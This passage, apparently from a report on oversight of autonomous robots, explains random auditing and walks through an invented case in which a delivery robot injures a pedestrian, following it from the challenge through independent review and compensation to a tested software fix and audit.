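A random audit is unlikely to find rare disasters. If one decision in 100,000 causes a serious injury, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including one. Serious injuries therefore need automatic referral, and the audit is better suited to common errors that people rarely report, such as blocking a wheelchair. The auditor can also draw extra cases from risky categories if she weights them correctly when estimating the total.

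### An invented case from filing to verified fix

On 2 March 2027, Joan Pruitt, who is 71 and uses a walking frame, is standing behind a delivery robot outside a pharmacy. The robot reverses to let a pushchair past, knocks her over and breaks her wrist. Its operator runs 500 robots under a city permit. Pruitt, the operator and the procedure are invented, and no city has adopted the procedure in this form.

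| Date in 2027 | Step | Document | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The robot's jolt sensor triggers a lock on the record, and a copy goes to an outside archive | Locked record and its fingerprint | Operator's data manager |
| 4 March | Pruitt's daughter files a challenge, and the city asks the pharmacy to keep its camera footage | Challenge form and preservation request | City intake clerk |
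| 5 March | The city bars the fleet from reversing with anyone within two metres behind | Interim restriction | City permit officer |
| 8 March | Pruitt learns who ran the robot, who will decide and by when | First reply | Operator's complaints manager |
| 10 March | The city draws an independent reviewer by lot | Appointment notice | City intake clerk |
| 17 March | The reviewer watches footage that stops before the impact and writes down her view | Timestamped first finding | Reviewer |
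| 22 March | The operator explains the robot's action | Statement and software log | Operator's safety engineer |
| 25 March | Pruitt's expert replays the scene with 20 variations | Expert report | Pruitt's expert |
| 9 April | The reviewer upholds the challenge | Published decision and order | Reviewer |
| 23 April | The operator pays Pruitt $18,000 | Payment receipt | Operator's finance director |
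| 30 April | The operator finishes searching the fleet's records | Search report | Operator's safety engineer |
| 17 May | The first software fix fails an outside test | Test report | Laboratory director |
| 4 June | A second version passes | Test report | Laboratory director |
| 7 June | The city lets 50 updated robots reverse normally, and the other 450 a week later | Conditional permission | City permit officer |
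| 16 July | The city accepts the fix and closes the case | Verification report and letter to Pruitt | City permit officer |

The rear camera had shown Pruitt for four seconds. The software classified her and her frame as street furniture and calculated that the robot could reverse and still leave a 25-centimetre gap. She then moved half a step forward. The operator argues that nobody could have predicted that step and that its own rules require only 20 centimetres from fixed objects.

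The reviewer accepts that the robot couldn't have predicted the step. But its camera could detect a person, and a careful person pulling a cart backwards would have looked round and waited. Complying with a rule for street furniture is no defence. Two seconds of data from the rear distance sensor are missing because the operator had shortened the storage period to save money. The reviewer assumes the sensor registered Pruitt, and notes that the camera footage would have been enough anyway.

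Her order requires a plain explanation and compensation for medical bills, home help and pain. It also requires the distance sensor's data to be stored in full and the software to be changed so that the robots do not reverse towards a person who is close behind them. The search of the 100 days before the injury shows that robots had reversed with a person behind them about 50,000 times and had come within 20 centimetres of someone 100 times, or about once in every 500 reversals. The robots had touched three of those people, including a man whose challenge another reviewer had dismissed in January. The city reopens his case.

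The operator's engineers first teach the software to recognise walking frames. It fails nine of the laboratory's 200 test scenes, mostly those with people on crutches or bending over prams. If the order had mentioned only walking frames, the operator could have claimed success. The second version makes the robot wait whenever it detects something behind it that isn't a fixed object on its map. This version passes all 200 scenes and another 100 that the engineers have never seen.

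By mid-July the updated robots have reversed with a person behind them about 15,000 times, with no unsafe approach in the operator's log. An auditor chosen by the city watches a random sample of 300 of those reversals, along with every one in which a robot registered a jolt, and finds nothing missing from the log. The result supports a failure rate below 1 in 5,000, at most a tenth of the earlier rate. The permit officer sends Pruitt the figures, and the man from January receives his new decision the same week.
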